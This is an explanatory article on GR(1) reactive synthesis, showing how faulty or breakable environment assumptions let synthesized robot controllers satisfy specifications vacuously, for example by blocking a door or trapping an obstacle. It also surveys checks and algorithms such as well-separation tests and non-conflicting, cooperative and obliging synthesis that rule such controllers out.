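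GF(b1 → f = 1) and GF(f = 1).

Whenever the lift is on floor 1, "b1 → f = 1" is true, so the guarantee that the lift visits floor 1 infinitely often implies the guarantee about requests. The same is true of the other two floors, so three of the six recurrence guarantees are redundant.

Maoz and Shalom found that vacuities are common in GR(1) benchmark specifications from the literature and that their method detects them efficiently. Removing the vacuous elements could also reduce synthesis time significantly. This is consistent with the bound for GR(1), which is proportional to the number of recurrence guarantees. For the lift, removing the redundant guarantees would cut that number from six to three.

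*Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) applies a similar check to programs with integer variables. It looks for vacuous requirements before constructing the synthesis game, because the procedures that solve the game cannot easily recover this information.

However, automatically deleting a redundant guarantee can hide a mistake. The lift specification requires the lift to visit every floor infinitely often, which makes the three guarantees about requests redundant. It also forbids the lift to move up when there are no requests. If nobody ever presses a button, a lift that starts on floor 1 can't visit the other floors, so the specification is unrealizable. Deleting the three redundant guarantees wouldn't fix this. Removing the requirement to visit every floor infinitely often would make the specification realizable, and the lift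 would still have to answer its calls.

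## How can an assumption let the agent pass without doing its mission?

Unlike a redundant guarantee, a faulty assumption can remove the robot's duties. Synthesis may then return a controller that satisfies the specification but never completes the mission, and the tool still reports "realizable".

Three faults can have this effect, and each needs a different check.

| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
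| The assumptions contradict each other | The door is always shut, and it opens infinitely often | Look for a trace that satisfies all the assumptions |
| The assumptions include the goal | The parcel that the robot has to deliver will get to B somehow | Look for a trace that satisfies the assumptions but not the mission |
| The agent can break the assumptions | The door opens infinitely often, but never while the robot is standing at it | Solve a game between the agent and the environment |

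If the assumptions contradict each other, no trace satisfies them all. Every controller then meets the specification, including one that leaves the robot in H. Chatterjee and colleagues list "false" as the extreme case of an assumption that makes a specification trivially realizable.

An assumption that includes the goal can look more reasonable. Suppose the mission is to get a parcel into B, and a sensor reports whether it is there. The designer assumes that the parcel eventually arrives. The environment can satisfy this assumption if a person is free to carry the parcel. But the specification is now F parcelInB → F parcelInB, which is true of every trace, so the robot doesn't have to move.

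Assumptions that the agent can stop the environment from satisfying are harder to find, because they can pass both of the simpler checks. Some traces satisfy them, and they don't imply the mission. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win if no player gets injured. The coach can avoid breaking the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

### A robot that blocks the door

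*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) gives an example with two assumptions, that a door always eventually opens and that it never opens while the robot is standing just inside it. If the robot stands there forever, the assumptions can't both hold, so the robot no longer has to carry out its mission.

The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the door swings out over the doorway and has a safety catch. While the robot is in A, a shut door can't open, although an open door can stay open:

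G((inA ∧ ¬open) → X ¬open).

Suppose also that the door is shut at the first step. The delivery specification still assumes GF open and requires F inB. A controller can now satisfy it by going to A and staying there:

{inA}, {inA}, {inA}, …

The door is shut when the robot arrives, and the catch keeps it shut for as long as the robot stays. This makes GF open false, so the specification is true. The patient controller, which guarantees delivery at the ordinary door, produces this trace and blocks the door forever.

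The mission is still possible. If the robot waits in H for one step, the door may open and stay open long enough for the robot to cross:

{inH}, {open, inA}, {open, inB}, …

But the robot can't rely on this, because the environment can open the door whenever the robot is in H and shut it whenever the robot is in A. If the robot keeps returning to H, the door opens infinitely often but the robot never crosses. Against this environment, a controller can satisfy the specification only by eventually blocking the door permanently. The specification is therefore realizable even though its assumptions are too weak for the mission.

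Ehlers and colleagues note that the designer could remove the problem by allowing the door to stay shut while the robot is standing there. In the running example, the assumption becomes

GF(open ∨ inA).

The robot can't break this assumption by waiting in A. The specification is now unrealizable, as it should be, and the designer can look for what is missing. Adding the assumption that the door, once open, stays open for at least two steps makes the specification realizable. The robot then waits in H until the door opens, goes to A and crosses.

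They warn, however, that such cases can be numerous and hard to find, so adding an exception for each one would defeat the purpose of synthesis. In their main example, a robot patrols between two cells of a 15-by-8 grid that it shares with a moving obstacle, which may be a person or another robot. When the two are next to each other, neither may move toward the other. The designer assumes that the obstacle will eventually move away if it has been next to the robot for a long time.

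When the obstacle is in a corner, the synthesized controller often drives the robot toward it and traps it there. The robot heads for its goal only if the goal is already very close. Since a trapped obstacle can't move away, the assumption fails and the robot never has to finish its patrol.

### Satisfiable and environment-realizable assumptions

An assumption is environment-realizable if the environment has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the agent does. The assumptions about the door with the safety catch are satisfiable, because the door can keep opening if the robot stays away from A. But they aren't environment-realizable, because the robot can go to A and stay there.

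Chatterjee and colleagues require every assumption to be environment-realizable, meaning that the environment can ensure it holds. In one of their examples, the agent controls an output and the environment controls an input. The specification, out U in, requires the output to stay on until the input arrives. This is unrealizable because the input may never arrive. Assuming F in, that the input eventually arrives, makes the specification realizable in the intended way. Assuming F out, that the output eventually turns on, also makes it realizable, but only because the agent can make the assumption false by keeping the output off forever. The requirement rules out F out because, although it is satisfiable, an environment that controls only the input cannot ensure it.

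The agent may be able to cause an assumption to fail even if the assumption mainly describes what the environment does. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the assumptions are that users make infinitely many requests and that they never repeat a request before the system has granted it. If the system never grants anything, then after their first request the users break the second assumption if they make another request and the first if they don't. The strict reading of GR(1) rules this out if the system has to grant each request at the next step, because the system would violate a safety rule first. It doesn't rule this out if the system only has to grant each request eventually.

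A synthesis tool can check environment-realizability if the designer swaps the players' roles, so that the environment has to achieve the assumptions against the agent. Bloem and colleagues consider environment-realizability a rather strong condition. The environment has to succeed against every behavior of the agent, which can include behavior the agent's own rules forbid.

### Testing for well-separation

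Environment-realizability means only that the environment can satisfy its assumptions if it plays well from the start. The environment may still make a legal move that lets the agent break them later. For example, suppose the door with the safety catch doesn't have to start shut. The environment can satisfy GF open by holding the door open at every step. But if it ever shuts the door while the robot is in A, the robot can keep the door shut forever.

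A specification is well-separated if the agent can't force the environment to break its assumptions from any situation that can arise. The term comes from Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli, who proposed a modified GR(1) game to check for it. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed the analysis further. The test, as Conner and colleagues implement it, works as follows:

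1. Keep all the conditions on the environment.
2. Drop the agent's start conditions and safety rules.
3. Replace the agent's recurrence guarantee with False, which the agent can never achieve.
4. Compute the agent's winning region with the ordinary GR(1) algorithm.
5. Check whether the play can reach that region without the environment having broken a rule.

The agent has no achievable goal in this game, so it can win only by making an assumption fail. If the play can reach the winning region, the specification is not well-separated.

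For the ordinary door, the winning region is empty, because the environment can open the door at any step. With the safety catch, the region contains one state, A-shut. If the robot stays there, the door can't open. From each of the other five states, the environment can open the door or hold it open, so the robot can't force a violation.

Maoz and Ringert distinguish several ways a specification can fail the test. In P-all cases, the agent can force a violation of an assumption whatever legal start the environment chooses. In P-reach cases, it can only do this from some of the situations that can arise. A second label gives the kind of assumption violated: E-ini for a condition on the start, E-safe for a safety assumption, and E-just for a recurrence assumption, which much of the literature calls "justice". The door with the safety catch can produce several of these cases.

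| Assumptions in addition to the safety catch | Case |
|---|---|
| The door starts shut and is open infinitely often | P-all, E-just |
| The door is open infinitely often and may start open or shut | P-reach, E-just |
| The door starts shut and is open at least once in every k steps | P-all, E-safe |

In the last row, the robot stays in A until the bound requires the environment to open the door. The safety catch forbids opening it, so the environment has no legal move.

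Maoz and Ringert also compute a strategy the agent can use to force the violation, and a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem, called a core. They evaluated their tools on 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation is common. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) later proposed heuristics that detect it faster, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*.

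### The forklift that stopped forever

This fault has also stopped a physical robot. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built a small forklift that had to keep picking up cargo at one station and delivering it to another. An early version of their specification included two assumptions:

- While the forklift is stopped, the reading of its station sensor doesn't change.
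- If the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

The synthesized controller sometimes made the second assumption false, although each assumption sounds like a plain fact about forklifts. The second assumption required the environment to eventually let the forklift leave a station once it had driven forward there. The controller drove the forklift forward on a station and, if it was still on the station at the next step, stopped it forever. The forklift could then never leave, because the sensor had to keep reporting a station for as long as the forklift stood still. Since this made the assumption false, the forklift no longer had to deliver anything.

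To find the cause, Maoz and Ringert had their synthesis tool label every transition in the controller with its reason. A transition could achieve a recurrence guarantee, work toward one, or prevent the environment from satisfying a recurrence assumption. The labels led them to the assumption about leaving the station, which they changed. That controller had only 80 states. The final controller for the same version of the robot had 3,412, and toward the end of the project the controllers were too large to inspect by hand.

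Another of their assumptions, that the view ahead would eventually be clear if the forklift turned, came close to including the goal. When something blocked the forklift, it turned once, then stopped and waited for the obstacle to disappear, because the assumption guaranteed that the environment would clear the way. In the corrected version, the forklift gets a clear view if it backs up or turns, unless it then decides to stop or drive forward.

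A robot can also stop forever because a sensor error, rather than its controller, broke an assumption. A later version of the forklift ran without pauses between steps and got less reliable sensor readings. Once, the sensor wrongly reported a station, so the forklift stopped to drop its cargo. The next reading showed no station, which broke the assumption that the reading doesn't change while the forklift is stopped, and the forklift went into an endless loop of stopping.

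### A comparison of assumptions about failed actions

Conner and colleagues studied the problem in controllers whose actions can fail. Their controllers activate one capability at a time, such as moving, grabbing an item or writing to a log, and the environment returns the result at the next step. They compared two ways of handling an environment that could return failure every time.

- **Fair-Outcome** adds an assumption for each capability that can fail: GF(try → X success).
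- **System-Goal** adds no fairness assumption and weakens the guarantee instead. Infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or one of its attempts fails.

The experiments covered both formulations with and without a "pending" flag, which records that the robot has tried a capability and not yet succeeded. They also compared a one-hot encoding, which gives each capability its own proposition, with an enumerated encoding, which stores the number of the active capability in binary. These choices give up to eight configurations for each task.

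There were six comparisons, drawn from four kinds of task:

- a coffee machine, in a basic version and in an extended version whose actions can fail
- a puzzle in which a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers
- a simulated robot that has to bring butter and bread to a dining table, in one version without doors and one in which it must first open the fridge and pantry
- a quadcopter that has to fly through four gates and return home.

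The order in which a specification declares its variables can affect the synthesis time and the controller the tool returns. Conner and colleagues therefore repeated most configurations with 20 or 40 random orders. An automatic audit then searched each controller for traps, which are loops from which the controller can no longer reach the goal. If the audit found a trap, the software did not turn the strategy into an executable controller.

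The table shows the results for the five comparisons in which actions can fail. "Executable" means the strategy passed the audit and the software turned it into a controller.

| Task | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with pending flag | System-Goal without pending flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended coffee machine | executable | executable | executable |
| River crossing | unrealizable | executable | executable |
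| Delivery without doors | unrealizable | trap | executable |
| Delivery with doors | unrealizable | trap | executable |
| Quadcopter | executable | trap | executable |

For the delivery with doors, the two Fair-Outcome results cover only the enumerated encoding, because the one-hot versions did not finish within ten hours.

### Writing to a log satisfies the assumption

Like the version with "pending" discussed earlier, GF(try → X success) expresses only weak fairness, FG try → GF success, because "try → X success" is also true at every step at which the robot isn't trying. The assumption requires the environment to let the robot succeed only if, from some point on, the robot tries at every step. It therefore doesn't guarantee that repeated attempts eventually succeed, although it looks as if it does.

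In the river puzzle, the farmer can't attempt a crossing at every step, because the specification requires a log entry after every failed crossing. The environment can therefore satisfy the assumption during the logging steps and make every crossing fail.

| Step | Report on the last action | New action | Is "try → X success" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | cross | no, because the crossing fails |
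| 2 | crossing failed | write to the log | yes, because the farmer isn't trying to cross |
| 3 | log entry written | cross | no, because the crossing fails |
| 4 | crossing failed | write to the log | yes, because the farmer isn't trying to cross |

If this goes on forever, the formula is true at every second step, and so infinitely often. Nobody ever crosses a river, so the task is unrealizable under both encodings. The delivery robot has the same problem, because it must log each failed move before it can try again. The extended coffee machine doesn't have to log anything and can retry a failed action at every step until it succeeds, so weak fairness is enough.

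The quadcopter task is realizable for a different reason. Its goal is to end in either "finished" or "failed", so the controller can respond to a failure by ending the flight.

### The pending flag lets the robot give up

The natural repair is to replace "try" with the pending flag:

GF(pending → X success).

The flag becomes true when the robot tries a capability and stays true until the capability succeeds, including while the robot writes to the log. The environment can no longer satisfy the assumption during logging steps, and both the river crossing and the delivery become realizable.

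However, a capability can report success only after the robot has tried it. Suppose the robot tries to move, fails, and never tries again. The flag stays true forever and success can never occur, so the robot has made the assumption false by giving up, and it no longer has to reach its goal.

Conner and colleagues found a controller that passes without finishing its mission in the delivery task without doors. Its strategy contains a loop of three states (72, 73 and 83) in which the robot keeps activating "place item" and never tries to move again, although an earlier move is still pending. The loop traps the robot because no transition leaves it, and none of the three states counts as finishing the delivery. The strategy is still a correct solution to the GR(1) game, because every infinite run through the loop violates the assumption about moving. The same strategy contained eleven other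 traps.

For the delivery without doors, the audit found at least one trap in each of 44 trials, which covered 22 variable orders for each of the two encodings, so the traps did not depend on an unlucky choice of either. It also found traps in the quadcopter controllers under both encodings. Synthesizing one of these controllers took 9.4 hours, and the other took 16.6 hours on a faster computer.

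Synthesis time and memory use were poor indicators of a trap. In the delivery task without doors, peak memory for the configurations with traps was within 6% of that for the corresponding System-Goal configurations without the flag. Synthesis took 1.4 to 2 times as long, but it was also slow for some sound configurations.

Conner and colleagues also tried to stop the robot from giving up by adding the guarantee

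GF(pending → try)

for each capability with a pending flag. In the two specifications where they tested this, the new strategy had the same states and transitions as the old one, including the trap in the delivery task. The added condition is itself a recurrence guarantee, so the robot no longer has to meet it once a recurrence assumption fails. They suggest safety rules about retrying, with an explicit way to abandon a task, as a possible alternative.

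### Why strong fairness is different

Strong fairness avoids both the logging problem and the problem of giving up:

GF try → GF success.

If the farmer keeps trying to cross, the environment must eventually let a crossing succeed, however many log entries come in between. If the farmer gives up, GF try is false, so the assumption is true and the farmer still has to complete the mission.

The version with the pending flag fails because it doesn't require the robot to keep trying. Adding that condition gives

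(FG pending ∧ GF try) → GF success,

which has the form of strong weak fairness. Here it is equivalent to strong fairness. If the robot tries infinitely often but succeeds only finitely often, the first attempt after the last success makes the flag true forever.

However, strong fairness doesn't fit GR(1), and it doesn't protect against every way of breaking an assumption. At the door with the safety catch, the strong assumption about the porter was

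GF inA → GF(inA ∧ X open).

A robot that stands in A in front of a shut door makes this assumption false, because it keeps the left-hand side true and prevents the right-hand side from becoming true. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid such conflicts by using live edges, moves that the environment can legally make. They show that the combined safety and fairness assumptions they compute are environment-realizable.

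### What the two checks found

The well-separation test flagged every specification that combined Fair-Outcome, the pending flag and actions that can fail. All were P-all, E-just cases, since the robot can always give up after its first failed attempt. But the flagged specifications for the extended coffee machine and the river crossing still produced controllers that passed the audit. In Conner and colleagues' experiments, every trap came from a specification that was not well-separated, though they leave open whether this holds in general.

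The test can also flag something that the robot would never do. In the delivery task without doors, it flagged even the System-Goal specifications because of an assumption that the robot never carries two items at once. The robot's own rules forbid it to grab a second item, but the test leaves those rules out. In the test's game, the robot can therefore pick up two items, and the environment then can't satisfy its assumption about what the robot is currently carrying.

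Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption so that it restricted the next state instead of the current one. The environment then has to rule out the second item in advance, for example by making the second grab fail. The warning disappeared in all seven configurations they reran, and the synthesized strategies did not change. The two configurations that combined Fair-Outcome with the pending flag still failed the well-separation test because of their recurrence assumptions, and they had the same traps as before.

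### The recommended formulation and its limit

Conner and colleagues recommend System-Goal without the pending flag. Within their time limits, it was the only formulation that gave executable controllers under both encodings in all six comparisons. For one capability, its guarantee is

GF(goal ∨ (try ∧ X ¬success)).

The formulation has no fairness assumption, so the robot can't get out of its mission by making one false.

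They also recommend starting with the enumerated encoding, because it was faster in five of the six comparisons with this formulation. For the delivery without doors, the average time to check realizability fell from 449 seconds to 149. With doors, it fell from about seven hours to four minutes, although this result comes from a single variable order. Only the river crossing was slower, taking 91 milliseconds instead of 54.

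The weakness of System-Goal is that failures satisfy the guarantee. If attempts keep failing forever, the robot never has to reach its goal, even if other attempts succeed in between. The formula is equivalent to

FG(try → X success) → GF goal.

The guarantee still assumes persistence, meaning that from some point on, every attempt succeeds. A farmer who forever loses one crossing in ten to the wind has no guarantee of getting the goat across. Strong fairness would provide one, because the farmer could repeat each crossing until it worked.

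A controller may do better than its guarantee. In a simulated run of the river puzzle, Conner and colleagues injected repeated but not continual failures, and the farmer still got everything across. The audit adds some assurance by confirming that the controller can still reach the goal from every state. But it doesn't prove that the controller will get there, because a run can stay in a loop forever without taking the exit that leads to the goal.

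The quadcopter can reach its goal without completing its mission, because the specification accepts "failed" as an end state. Conner and colleagues made more than a dozen flights with a real quadcopter. On several, it briefly lost its position tracking and its onboard software aborted the planned route. The controller then logged the failure, landed the quadcopter and switched off its motors, which satisfied the specification even though the route was unfinished.

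## Can a controller be made not to exploit its assumptions?

A synthesis algorithm can rule out controllers that win by blocking the environment if it also requires the agent to leave the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions made about it. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, by Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, develops such an algorithm for GR(1) and illustrates it with a robot and a moving obstacle in a six-cell maze.

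| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | robot's goal | passage | obstacle's goal |
| Lower row | obstacle's goal and start | passage | robot's goal and start |

Walls separate the two left cells from each other and the two right cells from each other, so the only way between the rows is through the middle. At each step, the obstacle moves first and then the robot. Each can move one cell or stay, and neither can enter a cell the other occupies.

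The robot has to visit both its goals infinitely often. An obstacle parked in the middle of the passage could prevent this, so the designer assumes that the obstacle is another robot, which visits both its own goals infinitely often. The other robot therefore has to keep moving out of the passage.

The intended strategy is to take turns. The robot waits in its corner until the obstacle has gone to the upper row, then moves to the lower middle cell. When the obstacle reaches the upper right, the robot goes up and across to the upper left. The two later return to the lower row in the same way.

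The GR(1) tool slugs returned a different strategy. If the obstacle goes to the upper row, the robot moves to the lower left cell and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't start moving at once, the robot parks in the lower middle cell and traps the obstacle in its corner. In both cases the obstacle can never again visit one of its goals, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to visit its own goals.

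### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

A strategy is non-conflicting if, after any finite sequence of moves that it allows, the environment can still satisfy all its recurrence assumptions while the agent goes on following the strategy. In symbols,

pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ 𝒜),

where L(f) is the set of infinite plays possible under the strategy f, 𝒜 is the set of plays that satisfy the recurrence assumptions, and pfx gives the finite beginnings of a set of plays. The parking strategy fails this test as soon as the robot has settled in the lower left cell. The turn-taking strategy passes it, because the obstacle can always reach its next goal.

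The agent must still satisfy the original specification, so a non-conflicting strategy achieves the guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions whenever it can.

A designer can't get the same effect by adding another LTL formula to the specification. An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, but whether a strategy is non-conflicting also depends on what else could have happened. Suppose the robot can bolt the door, and a person outside can knock. One controller keeps the door bolted until the first knock, then unbolts it for good. Another keeps it bolted no matter who knocks. If nobody ever knocks, both produce the same trace. Only the first controller is non-conflicting, because under it the person could still knock at any step and then open the door infinitely often.

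The second controller also has traces on which people knock and the door stays bolted, but any formula that rules out the controller because of these traces also rules out some non-conflicting controllers. For any pattern of knocks, there is a non-conflicting controller that keeps the door bolted while the knocks follow that pattern and permanently unbolts it as soon as they deviate. Every trace of the second controller is therefore also a trace of some non-conflicting controller.

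The property belongs to branching-time logic, which can refer to possible continuations. Majumdar and colleagues write it as AG EF a, which means that from every state the play can reach, some continuation leads to a state where the assumption's condition a holds.

### Waiting only where the wait can end

The ordinary GR(1) algorithm lets the robot wait in any set of states where it can keep the assumption's condition false. It doesn't distinguish a robot waiting for a door to open from one holding the door shut. The new algorithm changes the part of the formula that deals with waiting and adds a fourth fixed point:

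νZ. μY. νX. μW. (g ∧ Cpre Z) ∨ Cpre Y ∨ (¬a ∧ CondPre(W, X ∧ ¬a)).

In the door example, where a step contains one move by each player, CondPre(W, V) contains the states that meet two conditions:

- Some door setting, followed by some robot move, leads into W.
- For every door setting, the robot has a move into W or V.

The second condition lets the robot wait safely, as before. Because W is a least fixed point, the first condition admits a waiting state only if a finite path leads from that state to the guarantee, or to a state that the algorithm has already found to be closer to the guarantee. The environment does not have to follow that path.

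For the ordinary door, with a = open and g = inB, the computation gives the same three rounds as before, and all six states are winning. A-shut still counts as a waiting state because the door could open and let the robot cross.

With the safety catch, a shut door cannot open while the robot is in A, so no move leads from A-shut to B. The algorithm therefore removes A-shut, leaving only the two B states. It correctly finds that the robot has no non-conflicting strategy from H, whereas ordinary synthesis returns the controller that blocks the door.

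The formula by itself keeps open a path to the agent's goals, but that path may not pass through every state the environment needs. Majumdar and colleagues therefore add a preliminary check. For each assumption, the program deletes the states where the assumption's condition holds and tests whether a play could still meet all the guarantees. If so, it adds the assumption to the guarantees. This doesn't change the specification's meaning, because 𝒜 → 𝒢 is equivalent to 𝒜 → (𝒢 ∧ 𝒜), but the algorithm then also keeps open a path to states where that condition holds.

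The fourth fixed point doesn't raise the asymptotic bound on the number of steps. A program can evaluate a formula with d alternating fixed points in on the order of N^⌈d/2⌉ steps, where N is the number of states, so three and four fixed points both give N². With m assumptions and n guarantees, the bound is again on the order of m·n·N² symbolic steps. If the algorithms process states one at a time instead of in sets, the new method has a worse bound than the classical one.

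### Larger mazes

Majumdar and colleagues added their algorithm to slugs and compared it with the ordinary one on larger versions of the maze. The table gives the number of states in each strategy and the time to compute it.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Ordinary GR(1) | Non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
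| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

The ordinary algorithm returned a blocking strategy every time. Its strategies are small partly because parking takes little planning, so comparing strategy sizes isn't fair.

In a fairer comparison, the obstacle could move two cells per step and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. This narrowed the gap between the two algorithms but didn't close it. In the 3 × 20 maze, the ordinary algorithm found a strategy with 3,926 states in 37 seconds, and the new one found a strategy with 6,000 states in 163 seconds. In the 63 × 2 maze, the ordinary algorithm took 2 seconds and the new one took 54. The new strategies are larger partly because they also record which assumption the robot is waiting for.

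They also tried a shortcut that considers only one assumption for each guarantee. It found no strategy in any maze wider than three cells, and in the original 3 × 20 maze it took longer than the full algorithm.

Even a non-conflicting robot can block the real obstacle if that obstacle is less flexible than the modeled one. In the maze, once the obstacle is in the upper row, the robot occupies the lower middle cell and waits for the obstacle to reach the upper right. If the obstacle first has to return to the lower left to recharge, the robot blocks it, and both wait forever. The robot is still non-conflicting because the model contains a path that satisfies the assumption, even though the real obstacle can't take it.

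### Cooperative mission plans

Ehlers and colleagues had already proposed a similar method for robots, after finding controllers that trap an obstacle in a corner. At every point of every execution, their cooperative controllers must allow some continuation that satisfies all the assumptions, including the safety assumptions. Non-conflictingness, by contrast, concerns only recurrence.

Their algorithm makes three changes to ordinary GR(1) synthesis:

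1. It deletes every robot move that would leave the environment without a legal move.
2. It requires every waiting state to have a path that leads closer to the robot's current goal.
3. It requires every winning state to have a path to each of the environment's goals that stays among the winning states.

The resulting controller pursues its own goals in turn and then gives the environment a chance to reach each of the environment's goals. If the environment moves away from one of those goals, the controller goes on to the next.

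For the 15-by-8 grid with the cornered obstacle, checking for a cooperative controller took 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary one. A maze-like 32-by-32 grid, with a door that always eventually opens, produced a game with about two million positions. Ordinary synthesis for this game took 28 seconds in total. Cooperative synthesis took 464 seconds, about 17 times as long, and used nearly three times the memory. That is acceptable for a controller that has to be computed only once, but a similar slowdown could make synthesis impractical for a larger mission.

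Ehlers and colleagues also show why setting an existing tool to prefer progress over waiting isn't enough. The synthesis tool in the verification framework jtlv lets the user rank three aims: reaching the current goal, getting closer to it, and taking a step on which the environment's current goal isn't met. On a small specification that the agent could satisfy cooperatively, all six rankings gave the same uncooperative controller. Forcing a violation of the assumptions took fewer steps than reaching the goal, so the algorithm found that strategy first and never produced the cooperative one.

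### Four goals for a controller

Cooperation is one of four goals that Bloem and colleagues set for synthesized systems:

- **Be correct.** Satisfy the guarantees whenever the environment satisfies the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy.** Satisfy the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- **Never give up.** If the agent can't guarantee success against every environment, it should still succeed when it can.
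- **Cooperate.** Allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

Their example of laziness is a flight control system designed to handle fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the implication "assumption → guarantee" lets the system stop serving planes altogether. A better system would just respond a little more slowly. A system that never gives up would try to handle all the planes in time, which might be possible as long as they didn't all signal an emergency together.

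Standard synthesis meets only the first goal. Bloem and colleagues show what is missing by assigning a score to each combination of assumption and guarantee, where only the order of the scores matters.

| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Cooperative view |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 1 | 1 |
| Only the guarantee holds | 1 | 0.75 |
| Only the assumption holds | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither holds | 1 | 0 |

A robot that parks on the obstacle's goal is fully correct under standard synthesis but ranks lowest in the cooperative view. Even a robot that fails its mission ranks higher if it leaves the obstacle free, because in a system with several components, one component that makes another fail can cause the whole system to fail.

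When Bloem and colleagues surveyed the field in 2014, no existing approach met all four goals. Non-conflicting synthesis doesn't meet them all either. Its controllers are cooperative as well as correct, but they may do anything after the environment breaks a safety assumption. If no non-conflicting strategy exists, the method produces no controller.

### Obliging games and rational environments

An obliging game generalizes the same idea to other kinds of objective. The agent must always achieve a strong objective, while keeping a weak one possible if the environment helps. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (Hausmann and Piterman, 2024) treats cooperative and environmentally-friendly GR(1) synthesis as special cases, in which the strong objective is the whole GR(1) implication and the weak objective is that all the assumptions hold.

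Majumdar and colleagues describe obliging games as harder to win than their own, because the agent must win whether or not the environment satisfies the assumptions. The two descriptions use different strong objectives. If the strong objective is the guarantee itself, the robot must reach B even if the door stays shut forever, which is impossible. If it is GF open → GF inB, the robot only has to keep the door free to open and cross when it can.

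One way to solve an obliging game is to convert it into an ordinary game. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) bounds the size of the resulting game when the strong objective is a parity condition and a Büchi automaton with q states recognizes the weak objective. The conversion multiplies the number of states by about q and adds two priorities to the parity condition.

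Hausmann and Piterman use larger moves, in which the agent proposes an entire infinite play that satisfies both objectives. The environment can follow this play forever or leave it at any of its own turns. If it leaves, the agent must propose another. The memory a strategy needs grows only linearly with the size of the weak objective, whereas earlier bounds were in general exponential. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) uses a solver for obliging games as a subroutine.

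Other approaches assume that the environment acts in its own interest. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur proposed assume-admissible synthesis, in which the agent has to succeed only against environments that avoid dominated strategies. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds whenever the other does and in at least one further case. At the ordinary door, an environment whose goal is GF open would never keep the door shut forever, because holding it open always achieves the goal. Majumdar and colleagues consider this a stronger assumption than their own, which is only that the environment satisfies its recurrence conditions if the agent doesn't prevent it. Assume-admissible synthesis also requires solving two synthesis problems, one for each player.

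Rational synthesis requires even more. It proposes a strategy for every component and, as Bloem and colleagues explain, relies on each component to follow its strategy as long as that strategy is optimal. This assumption is reasonable for software that one team controls but hard to justify for a person walking through a door.

Assume-guarantee synthesis requires two components that satisfy both specifications together, and each must keep working if the other is replaced by any version that still meets its specification. Such a pair may not exist. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the first component must send a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row, and the second must repeat each signal one step later, which it can do by copying the signal. If the second must also never stay silent for two steps in a row, the pair works when the first signals at every other step. But a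 first component that signals less often also meets its specification, and no second component can work with it, so there is no assume-guarantee solution.

### Kind controllers

Gorenstein and colleagues call a controller "kind" if it never prevents the environment from satisfying an assumption. They show how to synthesize kind controllers for GR(1) specifications that aren't well-separated, meaning the agent can force an assumption to fail.

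They evaluated the method on benchmark specifications from the literature and report that it is effective. The timings for non-conflicting and cooperative synthesis, by contrast, come mainly from robots and obstacles on grids. They also published the benchmarks, raw data and scripts so that others can repeat the experiments.

### Repair the specification or change the synthesis?

The case for changing the synthesis method is strongest when the assumptions are true and sufficient but the agent can still break them. The door with the safety catch is an example. Assuming that an open door stays open for at least two steps, the robot can deliver without blocking anything, but ordinary synthesis may return the controller that holds the door shut. Non-conflicting synthesis excludes that controller without changing the formulas.

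Ehlers and colleagues argue that extra safety rules sometimes can't do the same job. In their example, an agent controls a counter that runs from 0 to 3, starts at 2, and changes by at most 1 per step. The assumption is that the counter is 3 infinitely often, and the guarantee is that it is 0 infinitely often. An uncooperative agent can leave the counter at 2 forever. If a new rule forbids this, the agent can alternate between 1 and 2. A rule against moving from 1 to 2 would stop the counter from getting back from 0 to 3, and a rule against moving from 2 to 1 would stop it from reaching 0.

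The example is a weaker argument against repair in general. The agent alone controls the counter, so "3 infinitely often" shouldn't be an assumption. If the designer makes it a second guarantee instead, ordinary synthesis has to produce a counter that visits both 0 and 3. That repair isn't available when the environment shares control, as in the maze, because the robot can't guarantee that the obstacle will go anywhere.

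A better synthesis method can't correct an assumption that is false or that lets the controller avoid its mission. Non-conflicting synthesis would have ruled out the Lego forklift that stopped forever on a station, but not the one that turned once and then waited for the obstacle ahead to disappear. The environment could still remove the obstacle, so the second forklift wasn't preventing the assumption from being satisfied. Only changing the assumption could rule out its behavior. Maoz and Ringert wanted a tool to find cases where the controller forces a violation of the assumptions, so that an engineer could decide whether the behavior was desired.

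Some tools offer a related check. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, the documentation for the synthesis tool MTSA, describes a command that tests whether the assumptions are environment-realizable.

### When every winning controller fails the test

Some specifications that ordinary synthesis can realize have no non-conflicting controller. This happens for at least three reasons, which call for different responses.

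If the assumptions contradict each other, no continuation can satisfy them, so no controller is cooperative. Synthesis then fails instead of producing a robot that never moves.

The assumptions may also be too weak for the mission, as in the example of the door with the safety catch when the two-step assumption is left out. Against some environments, the robot can then satisfy the specification only by blocking the door. The designer has to learn more about the door or accept that the robot may not get through.

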